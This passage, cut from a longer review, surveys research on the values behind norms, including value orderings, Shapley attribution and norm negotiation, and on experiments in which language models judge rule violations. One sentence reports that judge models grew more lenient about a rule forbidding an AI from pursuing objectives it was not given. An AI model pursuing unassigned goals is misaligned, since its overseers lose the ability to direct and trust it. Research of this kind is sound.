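| Mount the pavement on the left | + | 0 | 0 | − |

We can compare two actions by the highest-ranked value on which they differ. An agent that ranks all three kinds of safety above progress will wait, while one that ranks its own safety first and progress second will mount the pavement.

If the oncoming car has gone, pulling out no longer endangers anyone, so both minus signs in its row become zeros. Pulling out is then better for progress than waiting, and better for pedestrians' safety than mounting the pavement, however the values are ordered. The agent breaks the norm of driving on the left, and it chooses which way to go round using the same values that justify breaking the norm. If the oncoming car is still there but the pavement is empty, the agent should mount the pavement.

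Bench-Capon and Modgil do not settle how to find the right ordering of values. One could try to infer it from past decisions, but several orderings can explain the same decisions. There are 24 ways to rank four values. Suppose we have seen an agent pull out when the road was clear, mount the pavement when only the pavement was clear, and wait when neither was. All 24 orderings explain the first two decisions, because in each case one action promoted progress and demoted nothing. The decision to wait rules out 14 orderings, and the remaining ten all rank pedestrians' safety and at least one other kind of safety above progress.

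These ten orderings lead to different decisions in some new cases. Suppose the agent is driving a lorry, the oncoming road user is a cyclist, and there are again people on the pavement. Pulling out would now endanger the cyclist but hardly threaten the lorry driver. Under eight of the ten orderings the agent should wait, but the other two rank the oncoming road user's safety below progress, so under those it should pull out. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the three earlier decisions.

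It is also unclear whether all agents should share one ordering of values. There is a case for this on the road, because drivers are safer when they can predict one another. But the hospital's parties disagree about the ordering. When an unconscious patient's doctor asks for the record in an emergency, an audience that puts open speech first releases it, but one that puts privacy or clear authorisation first does not. The lawyers can use value-based argumentation to see exactly why the doctors disagree with them, but it does not determine whose ordering the AI system should use.

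Agents that rank values differently may do better if they can reason about one another's rankings. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025), an overview of work at a research institute in Barcelona, describes a mechanism that lets agents analyse a norm from the standpoint of other agents' values as well as their own. Osman suggests that this could eventually help them negotiate over norms.

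Unlike adding up scores, an ordering doesn't require anyone to put the parties' values on a common scale, but it ignores amounts. If an agent ranks pedestrians' safety above progress, and the model marks any risk, however small, as negative, the agent will wait all night behind a fallen tree rather than creep past one pedestrian.

### Choosing norms by the values they support

The driver in the example takes the norm as given, but values can also matter earlier, when a community chooses its norms. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, describe earlier work that looks for the best subset of a list of candidate norms, given the society's preferences among the values. In a simple version, each norm gets a score for how far it supports each value, each value gets a weight, and a computer finds the set of compatible norms with the highest weighted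 total. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate norm | Privacy | Quick treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Release only with written consent | +3 | −2 |
| Release with any recorded consent | +1 | +1 |
| Log every release | +1 | 0 |

The hospital cannot adopt both consent norms. If privacy counts double, written consent scores 4, recorded consent 3 and the log 2, so the hospital should require written consent and keep a log. If the two values count equally, the scores are 1, 2 and 1, so the hospital should accept any recorded consent and keep a log. The log is in the best set under both weightings, so patients and doctors could adopt it without settling their priorities. The choice of consent norm depends on the weights, and somebody has to choose them, which is the usual problem with totals.

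Montes and Sierra instead fix the kinds of norm in advance and search for the best settings, such as the level of a fine. They test the method on a simulated society of 200 agents, ten of whom try to evade taxes. The agents are divided by wealth into five groups of equal size. In each round they pay taxes into a common fund, which grows by 5% and is then paid back to them. Four norms set the tax rate for each group, each group's share of the fund, the chance of catching an evader and the size of the fine.

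The society is meant to promote two values, equality and fairness. Montes and Sierra measure equality with the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth. They measure fairness by the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth of the population. They rescale both measures to an "alignment" score from −1 (worst) to 1 (best). Using a computer search, they found settings with an alignment of 0.95 for equality, and different settings that scored 0.93 for fairness.

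They also wanted to know how much each norm contributes. Here they borrow the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's earnings among members who may be worth more in some combinations than in others. The Shapley value of norm i with respect to value v is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |N′|! (|N| − |N′| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ A(N′ + i, v) − A(N′, v) ]

N is the full set of norms, |N| is the number of norms, and the sum runs over every subset N′ that leaves out norm i, including the empty one. A(N′, v) is the alignment of the subset with the value v. The bracket on the right measures how much adding norm i to the subset improves that alignment. The fraction on the left makes the sum an average over all the orders in which the norms could be added. A norm counts as absent when its settings amount to no regulation, such as a tax rate of zero.

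With two norms the formula is short. Norm 1 gets half of what it adds on its own plus half of what it adds when norm 2 is already there:

φ₁ = ½ [A(1) − A(neither)] + ½ [A(both) − A(2)]

Suppose the hospital has a consent norm and a logging norm, with these invented alignments:

| Norms in force | Privacy | Quick treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Consent form only | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Log only | 0.1 | 0 |
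| Both | 0.8 | −0.3 |

For privacy, the consent norm gets ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.55 and the log gets ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.25, which add up to the full 0.8. The log adds more when the consent form is also in place, perhaps because it exposes staff who skip the form. For quick treatment, the consent norm gets −0.3 and the log gets 0, which makes the log a "null norm" for that value. The hospital can now quantify how much the consent rule helps the patients' purpose and how much it hinders another party's.

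In the tax simulation, Montes and Sierra obtained these Shapley values:

| Norm | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Catching evaders | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Fines | 0.01 | 0.41 |

The equality figures add up to 0.62. The agents start with wealth spread evenly between 0 and 100, which gives a Gini index of about one third and an alignment of about 0.33. Adding 0.62 gives the 0.95 that the search found. Nearly all the improvement in equality comes from the tax rates, whereas fairness depends mostly on the other norms. However, each column describes the society that was best for that value, with its own tax rates and fines, so the table does not show the same rules serving two values. The formula would allow that comparison.

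Montes and Sierra compare the values directly in another test. They call a set of values compatible to degree d if every value in the set has an alignment of at least d with the norms. The rules that were best for equality scored −0.28 for fairness, while those best for fairness scored 0.60 for equality. A party that cares about equality could therefore accept the other party's rules much more easily than a party that cares about fairness could.

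They might not want to, though, because the rules that were best for fairness pushed evaders down partly by taking a great deal from everyone in the wealthier groups, and most law-abiding citizens ended up poorer too. Few people mean this by fairness. Osman observes that AI researchers have usually treated values as just labels, and that even income inequality can be measured with many competing formulas. In a study in preparation at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, doctors will mark which of four bioethical values each treatment of a patient promotes or demotes, and a program will then search for formulas that fit their answers.

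### One agreement or several

All these methods need the group's values as input, so if the parties have different values, somebody has to combine them first. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) represents a person's value system with ratings of how well each option serves each value and weights for how much each value matters. People can therefore disagree about what a value implies as well as about its importance.

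They illustrate this with four friends who must choose between a private car and car sharing. Each friend rates both options from 1 to 7 on power, tradition and safety. If we multiply these ratings by the weight the friend gives each value and add them up, one friend prefers the private car and the other three prefer sharing, but for different reasons. The second friend thinks sharing gives less power, rating it 2 against 6 for the private car, and favours it mainly because someone else would drive more safely. The third friend thinks the options are equally safe and that sharing gives more power. Sunstein calls this kind of agreement incompletely theorized.

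An earlier method by Lera-Leri and colleagues, which Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues use for comparison, combines everyone's value systems into one. An adjustable number, p, sets how much weight the method gives to people far from the result. At p = 1 it is utilitarian and minimises the total distance between the result and everyone's views. As p grows, it becomes egalitarian and minimises the largest distance. The friends, for example, rate the private car's safety at 7, 3, 3 and 1. For this rating alone, the utilitarian answer is 3, the median, and the egalitarian answer is 4, which is halfway between the extremes but is not a rating any of the friends gave.

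Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues think that a single consensus may represent nobody when people's values are far apart. In their method, each agent states its value system and how far it is willing to move from it. Two agents form a link if their views are close enough for both of them. Each agent then adjusts its ratings and weights in small steps, balancing its neighbours' views against its own original view, and drops a link if the gap becomes too wide. When the adjustments settle, each connected group shares one value system.

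An agent resists changes more strongly on the values it cares about more. If it gives a value the weight w, its resistance to moving a rating by a distance d is (d / (1 − w))². The second friend gives safety a weight of 0.6, so that friend's resistance to raising the private car's safety rating from 3 to 4 is (1 / 0.4)², or 6.25. The third friend gives safety a weight of 0.3, so their resistance to the same change is about 2.04.

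The largest test used data from 876 people in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, who had evaluated six energy policies. When agents would accept only small changes, the method produced 45 groups, many with only one member. As agents accepted larger changes, the number of groups fell to 8, then 3, then 1. With 8 groups, the policy of becoming the sustainable energy provider for the whole country ranked first in one group and last in another. In a second test, on survey data from 36 European countries, an intermediate limit on changes produced two groups, one closer to religious values and the other to permissive ones. Both groups still viewed divorce more favourably than adoption by same-sex couples.

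People ended up closer to their group's value system than they had been to a single consensus. Any method that allows more groups should produce some of this improvement, since a group of one suits its member perfectly. Having several agreements is useful only if people can live under different rules. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas. A hospital could perhaps let each patient choose how to give consent, but it needs a single answer when a patient is unconscious and the doctors and lawyers belong to different groups.

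### Negotiating over a hospital's norms

The parties could also bargain over the norms directly. *Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021) presents a system for this, using a hospital as its example. The hospital's administration cares most about patient safety and wants physicians to treat patients. Its legal department cares most about privacy and wants no disclosure of sensitive information without consent. A government agency cares most about national security and wants its officers to have access to patients' information. The legal department's requirements conflict with the administration's in a medical emergency, and with the agency's when a patient is involved in a security case.

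A norm in Nova has a type and four parts: t(subject, object, antecedent, consequent). The type is a commitment, a prohibition or an authorization. The subject is the agent the norm applies to, and the object is the agent on the other side of the relationship. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is the action or result it concerns. For example,

authorization(government officer, hospital administration, case, access patient information)

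lets an officer see a patient's information once the agency has presented a case. The hospital's administration is accountable to the officer for this norm. If the agency presents a case and the officer still cannot get the information, the administration has violated the authorization. An ordinary permission would not give the officer that claim.

Agents need a common vocabulary to negotiate. A public ontology, a structured list of concepts, supplies the names of roles, conditions and values. Each agent also has a private ontology, which the other agents do not see, that records how it thinks conditions affect values. For example, an agent may believe that written consent is better than verbal consent for privacy because it stays on record, but that verbal consent is better for patient safety because it is quicker to get in an emergency.

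An agent answers an offer by revising it. It can change who the norm applies to (for instance, narrowing "government agency" to "government officer"), the antecedent, the consequent, or the type (for instance, from an authorization to a prohibition). It scores each revision by adding the weights of the values the change helps and subtracting the weights of those it harms. If the administration gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and national security 0.3, narrowing the norm to one officer, which helps privacy and harms national security, scores 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. For an agency with the opposite weights, it scores −0.4. The agent begins with its highest-scoring offers and concedes more as the deadline approaches.

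In a sample negotiation, the agency asks for unconditional access for all its staff. The hospital replies with a prohibition. The agency then asks for access only when there is a case. The hospital accepts this condition but limits access to a single officer, which produces a norm that neither side began with.

Aydoğan and colleagues tested the system on 16 computer science students. Each student played the government agency and negotiated with software that played the hospital, once using Nova's strategy and once using a simpler baseline that conceded one step at a time regardless of the deadline. Seven students had the challenging task of winning access without restrictions. The other nine had the easier task of winning access for one officer with a case. The table gives the averages, with Nova's first in each pair. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations,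 corrected for small samples, and researchers usually call 0.8 large.

| Measure | Challenging: Nova, baseline | g | Easier: Nova, baseline | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint benefit (0 to 1) | 0.50, 0.28 | 1.07 | 0.50, 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rounds needed | 8.71, 11 | 0.61 | 8.56, 9.78 | 0.23 |
| Rating of the agreement (0 to 10) | 6.43, 3.71 | 0.71 | 7.78, 4.56 | 1.09* |
| Collaboration (1 to 7) | 4.50, 3.21 | 0.83 | 4.78, 3.33 | 0.82* |
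| Transparency (1 to 7) | 4.86, 4.71 | 0.07 | 4.78, 4.00 | 0.48* |

Only the three differences with an asterisk were statistically significant at the 5% level. The differences in joint benefit were close to significant, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.09. They arose partly because three students in each setting reached no agreement with the baseline. The evidence that Nova was faster is weak, with p-values of 0.27 and 0.37. In a group of seven, one student can also change the average a lot. In the challenging setting, one student rated Nova's agreement 1 and the baseline's 10, although the two agreements were similar.

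The results suggest that people like negotiating with software that adjusts its offers to their values, at least when their goals leave room for compromise. They are weaker evidence about agreement among several stakeholders, because every negotiation had two sides and concerned one norm. The experimenters also assigned the students their preferences, so nobody had to give up anything they really valued.

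Once the parties agree, Nova does not store their reasons with the norm. Its syntax includes a type, two agents, a condition and a result, but no value. The parties' ontologies also stay private. Aydoğan and colleagues mention, as future work, that agents could disclose which values they prioritise. They cite an earlier experiment in which people reached better agreements when they could ask about each other's goals.

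The omission matters when an unusual request arrives. Suppose the agency has a genuine case, but an automated program asks for the patient's information instead of an officer. A program might be acceptable or even better if the hospital insisted on a single officer so that fewer people would read the record, but it would be worse if the hospital wanted someone it could hold responsible for misuse. The norm specifies only a "government officer". The record of offers would help a little, since it would show that the hospital asked for the narrower wording and the agency gave way. Selby wants courts to look for this sort of evidence of a bargain, but it would not show why the hospital asked for that wording.

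Nova could record more than this without much difficulty, because each revision already has a score that depends on particular values. The software could attach those values to the part of the norm that changed, so "officer" would carry the note "privacy, requested by the hospital". Parties might object, because revealing what matters most to them would make them easier to exploit. They would also still have a motive to misstate their reasons.

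### Complying with a norm and endorsing it

Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, offer a more general account of how norms and values fit together, which they describe as a sketch and not a complete model. They treat norms as constraints and values as objectives. In a given state s, the norms define a set of acceptable actions, AR(s). The agent then picks the acceptable action that does best by its values:

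a*(s) = the action a in AR(s) with the highest V(s, a)

V combines the agent's values into one score. By default, the set of acceptable actions may include everything the norms do not forbid, or only what they explicitly permit or require. The second default leaves an agent with few options in situations nobody foresaw.

In the hospital emergency, the consent rule removes releasing the record from the AI system's options, however strongly the values favour it. The system can still look for a relative with authority to sign, or tell the doctor which colleague treated the patient last, if other rules allow it. It chooses among the permitted actions by their effect on privacy, authorisation and open speech.

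Values play a larger role when norms conflict. Suppose another hospital rule obliges staff to give emergency doctors any information they need. Either releasing or withholding the record now breaks a rule, so no action is acceptable. Sileno and Zurek would then use the values to decide which norm gives way in that state. The patient's chances therefore depend on whether anybody wrote the second rule. In Bench-Capon and Modgil's example, by contrast, values alone can justify the driver breaking a rule to pull out around an obstacle. Sileno and Zurek recognise that constraints can be incomplete or out of date and can exclude very good actions, but they treat reassessing norms as a separate task. They say people most need to refer to the values behind norms in hard cases.

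They also separate following a norm from endorsing it. An agent follows a community's norms to the extent that its own rules of conduct fit with what the community requires and forbids. Endorsement depends on the agent's values, each of which has a minimum acceptable score. A requirement is strongly acceptable to the agent if the required action reaches all of these minimums, weakly acceptable if it reaches only some, and strongly unacceptable if it reaches none.

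We can apply this to the invented scores for the hospital's requests. Suppose each party cares about one value, and its minimum is 0. The consent rule requires the AI system to withhold the record in all three cases below.

| Request | Patients | Lawyers | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, no consent | Acceptable (+4) | Acceptable (+3) | Acceptable (+3) |
| Consent on video | Unacceptable (−2) | Unacceptable (−1) | Unacceptable (−3) |
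| Unconscious patient | Acceptable (+1) | Acceptable (+3) | Unacceptable (−5) |

A record of compliance would show three identical refusals. With a record of endorsement, the hospital could see that everyone supports refusing the employer, that the video case needs a change nobody would oppose, and that the parties need to talk about emergencies. The labels are crude, however. Withholding the record in the emergency would be "weakly acceptable" to a person who cares about all three values, and it would get the same label if the score for open speech were −1 instead of −5.

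This formalism shows that perfect compliance is no evidence that the parties endorse what the system does. It also shows where a designer has to use judgment. Someone must interpret a rule's wording before the set of acceptable actions can be defined, so the set cannot help decide whether a video counts as written consent or a war memorial as a vehicle. The endorsement table depends on the parties having reported their scores and minimums honestly.

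The largest assumption is in V. Sileno and Zurek mention a weighted sum as a common way to combine values, but do not commit to any method. Their model can include the exchange rate between open speech and the other values, on which the emergency depended, but it provides no way to find that rate. They make the method of combining values part of an agent's role, so whoever defines the AI system's role at the hospital would choose the method. If the lawyers define the role, the doctors have reason to ask what exchange rate they used.

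## How do people and language models judge cases where wording and purpose conflict?

Whichever formal model a designer uses, a person or system still has to judge whether an act breaks a rule. At the hospital, the AI system makes that judgment. Psychologists have tested how people make such judgments, and researchers have since given language models the same tests.

### The service dog and the parrot

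The standard experiment uses a rule, a stated purpose and four cases. In one version, a restaurant's managers put up the notice "Dogs are forbidden" to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers.

| Case | Violates the wording? | Violates the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Vicky brings her noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| Paula brings a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
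| Josh brings a friend to lunch | No | No |

Participants rate how strongly they agree that each person broke the rule, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Suppose a participant gives Vicky 7, Louis 5, Paula 3 and Josh 1. Vicky and Louis, who violated the wording, average 6 and the other two average 2, so the effect of wording is 4 points. Vicky and Paula, who violated the purpose, average 5 and the other two average 3, so the effect of purpose is 2 points.

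In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida found that people use both wording and purpose but give wording more weight. Language models give similar answers, but the published experiments may have been in their training data. To find out whether models were repeating that material, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) ran five experiments on 13 models and recruited 115 new human participants for *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*.

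The first experiment used new cases written to match the published ones. The restaurant cases in the table are new, while the originals had a blind man with a guide dog and a customer with a naughty monkey. Other rules banned vehicles in a park, shoes in a home and the shooting of wild animals. The 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2) rated either the old cases or the new ones, which were written after the models' training data ended. The table gives the effects in points on the seven-point scale.

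| Effect | Old cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, people | 3.08 | 2.78 |
| Wording, range across the four models | 3.08 to 4.2 | 2.62 to 3.54 |
| Purpose, range across the four models | 1.7 to 2.56 | 2.43 to 3.19 |

The models responded to both wording and purpose in cases they could not have seen. Nunes and colleagues had expected the old and new cases to give the same results, but people and all four models gave wording slightly less weight in the new ones. This is good evidence that the models were not just repeating published answers. It is weaker evidence that they understand rules in general, because the new cases were similar to the old ones. A parrot is not very different from a monkey, and a model could apply what it had learned about guide dogs to service dogs.

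A second experiment used newer, smaller models: Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. Changing their instructions or reversing the rating scale made some difference, but wording and purpose always had clear effects. Across these variations, the median correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was about 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation is high partly because wording and purpose agree in half of the cases, where hardly anyone disputes that Vicky broke the rule and Josh did not.

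Models also vary less in their answers than people do. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of ratings for the same case averaged 1.16 among people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models. Nunes and colleagues had already adjusted each model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to match people's variation as closely as possible. The difference was statistically significant only for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, but the newer models also varied less than people. A hospital that asked 100 copies of one model how patients would judge a case would probably underestimate how much the patients disagree.

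Participants in these experiments judge whether somebody broke the rule, not what an official should do about it. A participant can think that Louis broke the rule and that the restaurant should let him in anyway, so high ratings for Louis don't show that people want officials to enforce the wording against him.

### More time and more reasoning

People rely more on wording when they have time to think. In a 2023 experiment by Brian Flanagan and colleagues, some participants had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds. When someone violated a rule's wording, the share of participants who said that person had broken the rule rose by about 48 percentage points under time pressure and 66 after a delay. The effect of purpose fell from 39 points under time pressure to 24 after a delay. One explanation is that the delay lets people suppress an immediate moral reaction. Struchiner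 and colleagues similarly found that moral purposes influenced spontaneous judgments, while more analytic conditions led people to follow the text.

Nunes and colleagues told language models either to answer within 4 seconds or to reflect for 15, although neither instruction changed how much computing the models did. The instructions did not change the judgments of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. They shifted the other models' judgments, some in the same direction as people's and some in the opposite direction. In cases where a person violated only the rule's wording, Claude 3 Opus judged the rule broken 89% of the time when told to hurry and 98% when told to reflect, compared with 54% and 70% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The choice of model therefore made more difference to someone like Louis than the instruction did.

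The final experiment varied how much five newer models could reason before answering. Each model judged a set of cases 60 times at low, medium and high "reasoning effort". GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no detectable change. GPT-OSS 120B found more violations at low effort than at medium or high. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of wording fell from 79 percentage points at low effort to 69 at high effort. Extra effort therefore made it rely slightly less on the wording, whereas a delay makes people rely on it more.

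Nunes and colleagues conclude that models usually apply rules without needing long deliberation. But a higher effort setting allows a model to reason more without forcing it to. In a small follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 produced visible reasoning for only 3 of 24 answers at high effort, so the setting may have increased reasoning less than its name suggests. The visible reasoning that Nunes and colleagues collected was mostly about the rule's wording, even where only its purpose was violated, and seldom mentioned what the rule was for. If that is typical, the hospital could not rely on records of visible reasoning to find out which purpose had influenced a decision.

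### Giving one rule two purposes

The experiments show that people and models respond to a rule's purpose. But the restaurant's rule has only one stated purpose, so the experiments don't show how people and models choose between two. A model that would admit the service dog might still have no settled way to choose between privacy and open speech when the hospital's emergency doctor asks for a record.

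*Purposes in law and in life*, by Almeida, Knobe and colleagues, uses stories about rules with two purposes. In one, all 50 members of a Brazilian city council vote to remove houses from the hillsides and ban new ones. Thirty want to raise the value of land near the city centre, which nearby slums have reduced. The other 20 want to protect the people in the slums from landslides. The law partly achieves both aims. In another version, 30 members want to prevent deaths and 20 want to raise land values.

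The 145 American participants read that courts needed to know the law's purpose, then rated how much they agreed that one of the two aims was that purpose. They agreed more when a majority of the lawmakers had held that aim. Whether the aim was morally good made no detectable difference. But average agreement was above the midpoint of the scale even for the minority's aim, which suggests that people think a law can have several purposes and that a minority's reasons count.

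This experiment comes closer to the hospital's situation, but participants only had to identify a purpose. Each person rated one of the two aims in a given story, so nobody had to rank them. Participants also didn't decide any case that divided the council, such as a well-anchored house that is safe from landslides but lowers the price of the land below it. Only the land-value group would have a reason to demolish that house.

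Almeida and colleagues also tested whether a rule's purpose can change. In one story, Lord Bacon fines trespassers to protect his poor neighbours from old land mines, then becomes prejudiced and uses the fines to keep poor people out. In other versions, a bad aim gives way to a good one. Participants tended to treat the current use as the rule's purpose, whether it was better or worse than the original. A separate sample of 150 lawyers and law students in Brazil did the same. Laypeople also judged a wall's purpose this way when the researchers replaced the rule with a wall.

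If this holds for rules with many authors, the way an official applies a rule could change what people think it is for. Suppose the hospital's system always applied the consent rule in the way that best protected the hospital from lawsuits. After some years, staff and patients might think the rule's purpose was to prevent lawsuits, even though the patients had agreed to it to protect privacy. The experiment gives only limited support for this, because Lord Bacon both made the rule and changed its use, so he did not override anyone else's reasons.

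A direct test would need eight cases instead of four, since the rule's wording and each of its two purposes could be violated or not. The purposes would conflict in four of them. Researchers could ask what an official should do, and vary which party held each purpose and how large each party was.

### Broad and narrow readings of a constitution

The rules that AI developers write are often much vaguer than a restaurant's ban on dogs. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They asked five other language models to judge whether chatbot responses complied with each rule. The responses came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, 5,000 of which they set aside for testing.

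For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For two rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One of these two requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and judges could understandably differ over whether an ordinary response, such as a soup recipe, does that.

He and colleagues also told the judges to read the rules either narrowly, as textualists do, or broadly, as purposivists do. They then looked at conversations where the two instructions led a judge to opposite verdicts. Without either instruction, all five models tended to give the verdict that matched the broad reading, but this depended on the rule. Broad readings dominated for "minimize existential risks for humanity", while most models read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism more narrowly.

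This need not conflict with the restaurant experiments, in which models usually gave wording more weight than purpose. "Dog" has a fairly definite meaning, while a phrase such as "humanity's benefit" gives a literal reader little to apply. Sunstein would call agreement on such a phrase agreement on an abstraction, so it is not surprising that the judges often had to supply the details.

He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the judges think a response complies and the rest think it doesn't, the entropy is

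H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97.

They tried two ways of reducing this disagreement. The first was to give every judge the same instruction about how to interpret rules, one of 12 they based on legal practice. They tested this on the five rules that divided the judges most, using all 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. Even an instruction that works settles only part of the hospital's problem, because five judges who all read the consent rule broadly could still disagree about whether to extend it to protect privacy or open speech.

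The other way was to rewrite the rules. A single model played 12 interpreters, each following one of the instructions, while another model revised the wording to make the interpreters agree. The researchers chose the five rules that divided these interpreters most, and the table shows the average entropy for those rules before and after the revision.

| Original rule (shortened) | Revised rule (shortened) | Before | After |
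|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
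| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Changing a few words greatly improved agreement among the 12 interpreters, lowering entropy from 0.413 to 0.033. That is about the difference between one interpreter dissenting in every conversation and one dissenting in only one conversation in twelve.

For each of these revisions, most of the seven people who compared the old and new wording saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet some of the revised rules ask for less. A response about soup does not oppose torture, so a strict reader could say that it breaks the original rule, but it satisfies a revision that only forbids condoning torture. If some stakeholders had supported the original because they wanted the model to speak out against cruelty, the revision would remove the disagreement by giving up what they wanted. He and colleagues acknowledge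 that more consistent judgments may not match what the rule's makers intended.

### One rule among 57

Some of the same researchers later tested how models apply many rules together. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), six judge models assessed 500 conversations against a simplified list of 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. Each model assessed the conversations against each rule separately, then again with the whole list provided.

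In one conversation, an exhausted parent asks a chatbot whether it is safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. The chatbot replies that it is generally considered safe, suggests a dose, and adds that it would probably try it in the parent's place. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it considered only the rule against giving regulated advice, such as medical advice, but found none when it considered all 57 rules.

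Depending on the judge, between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules showed a statistically significant change, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency. Many of the largest changes were to rules about style, such as being concise. But all six models also became more lenient about a rule that forbids an AI from pursuing objectives other than those it was given, and a developer would presumably want that rule to be strict.

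In Liao and colleagues' study, a conversation that violates any one rule is supposed to count as violating the whole list. They call a judge inconsistent if its verdict on the list doesn't match its verdicts on the individual rules. Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations when the list had two rules to 40–80% when it had all 57.

We should expect some of that rise because more rules give a judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly finds a violation 1% of the time when it considers each rule separately, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm among 57 rules is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁷, or about 44%. However, this cannot explain why the judges became more lenient about particular rules.

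It is also unclear which of the two verdicts is better. Courts often read one provision in light of others, and a judge who knows that a chatbot must be thorough as well as concise has a good reason to excuse a long answer. At the hospital, a model that reads the consent rule alongside a rule about helping emergency doctors might reasonably release a record it would otherwise withhold. But the judge may relax one rule when nobody has decided that the other should take priority.

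Liao and colleagues tried several ways to make the judges more consistent. Making them go through every rule in turn helped three models but made two worse. Training one model to match its verdicts on the whole list to its verdicts on each rule separately cut its inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5%. The researchers note that a developer could equally well train a judge in the opposite direction, and so has to choose which kind of verdict to trust.

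They also had a model rewrite the list. The two best versions added explicit priorities and exceptions. With these versions, the judge became consistent in 17.8% and 21.4% of the conversations where it had been inconsistent, and became inconsistent in only 4% of those where it had been consistent. But priorities do not always help. When the researchers restored the levels of authority from OpenAI's original document, three models became more consistent, two became less consistent, and one showed no significant change.

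### Requests that set two values against each other

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested conflicts between values directly. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They paired these values at random and had language models write requests that would be hard to answer without favouring one value in the pair. One request, which set social equity against business effectiveness, asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than rich cities.

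Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Claude Opus 4 helped score each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. Disagreement was the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values divided them more. A deviation of 1.5, which six scores of 2 and six of 5 would produce, counted as high. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and on more than 70,000 the differences were substantial across most models. On the question about internet prices, Claude Opus 4's answer supported equity, while GPT-4.1's emphasised profit.

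Models from the same company often had similar priorities. For example, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, and OpenAI models favoured efficiency. This is evidence about how models choose between values, which the restaurant experiments could not provide. But the models were answering a request, not applying a rule that people supported for different values. A model that favours equity in business advice might still follow the wording of a pricing rule, or side with the party that cared about profit.

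The researchers also tested whether five OpenAI models followed the company's published Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 judged each answer by majority vote, although o3 was also one of the five models tested. All five models failed on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most with one another, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues think many of these failures come from contradictions in the document. For instance, models must assume users have good intentions, but also avoid providing dangerous information. When a question could come from either a researcher or a criminal, any answer may break one of these rules.

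That explanation is plausible for the examples Zhang and colleagues discuss, but difficult requests could also divide models and cause mistakes even when the rules are clear. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, they say that differences in training data and methods probably contribute to the disagreement. They add that the requests were artificial, and that relying on Claude's values and on Claude models as judges may have biased the results.

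The three judges often disagreed about what the Model Spec required. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of 5,000 answers, o3 in 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5%. Their overall agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

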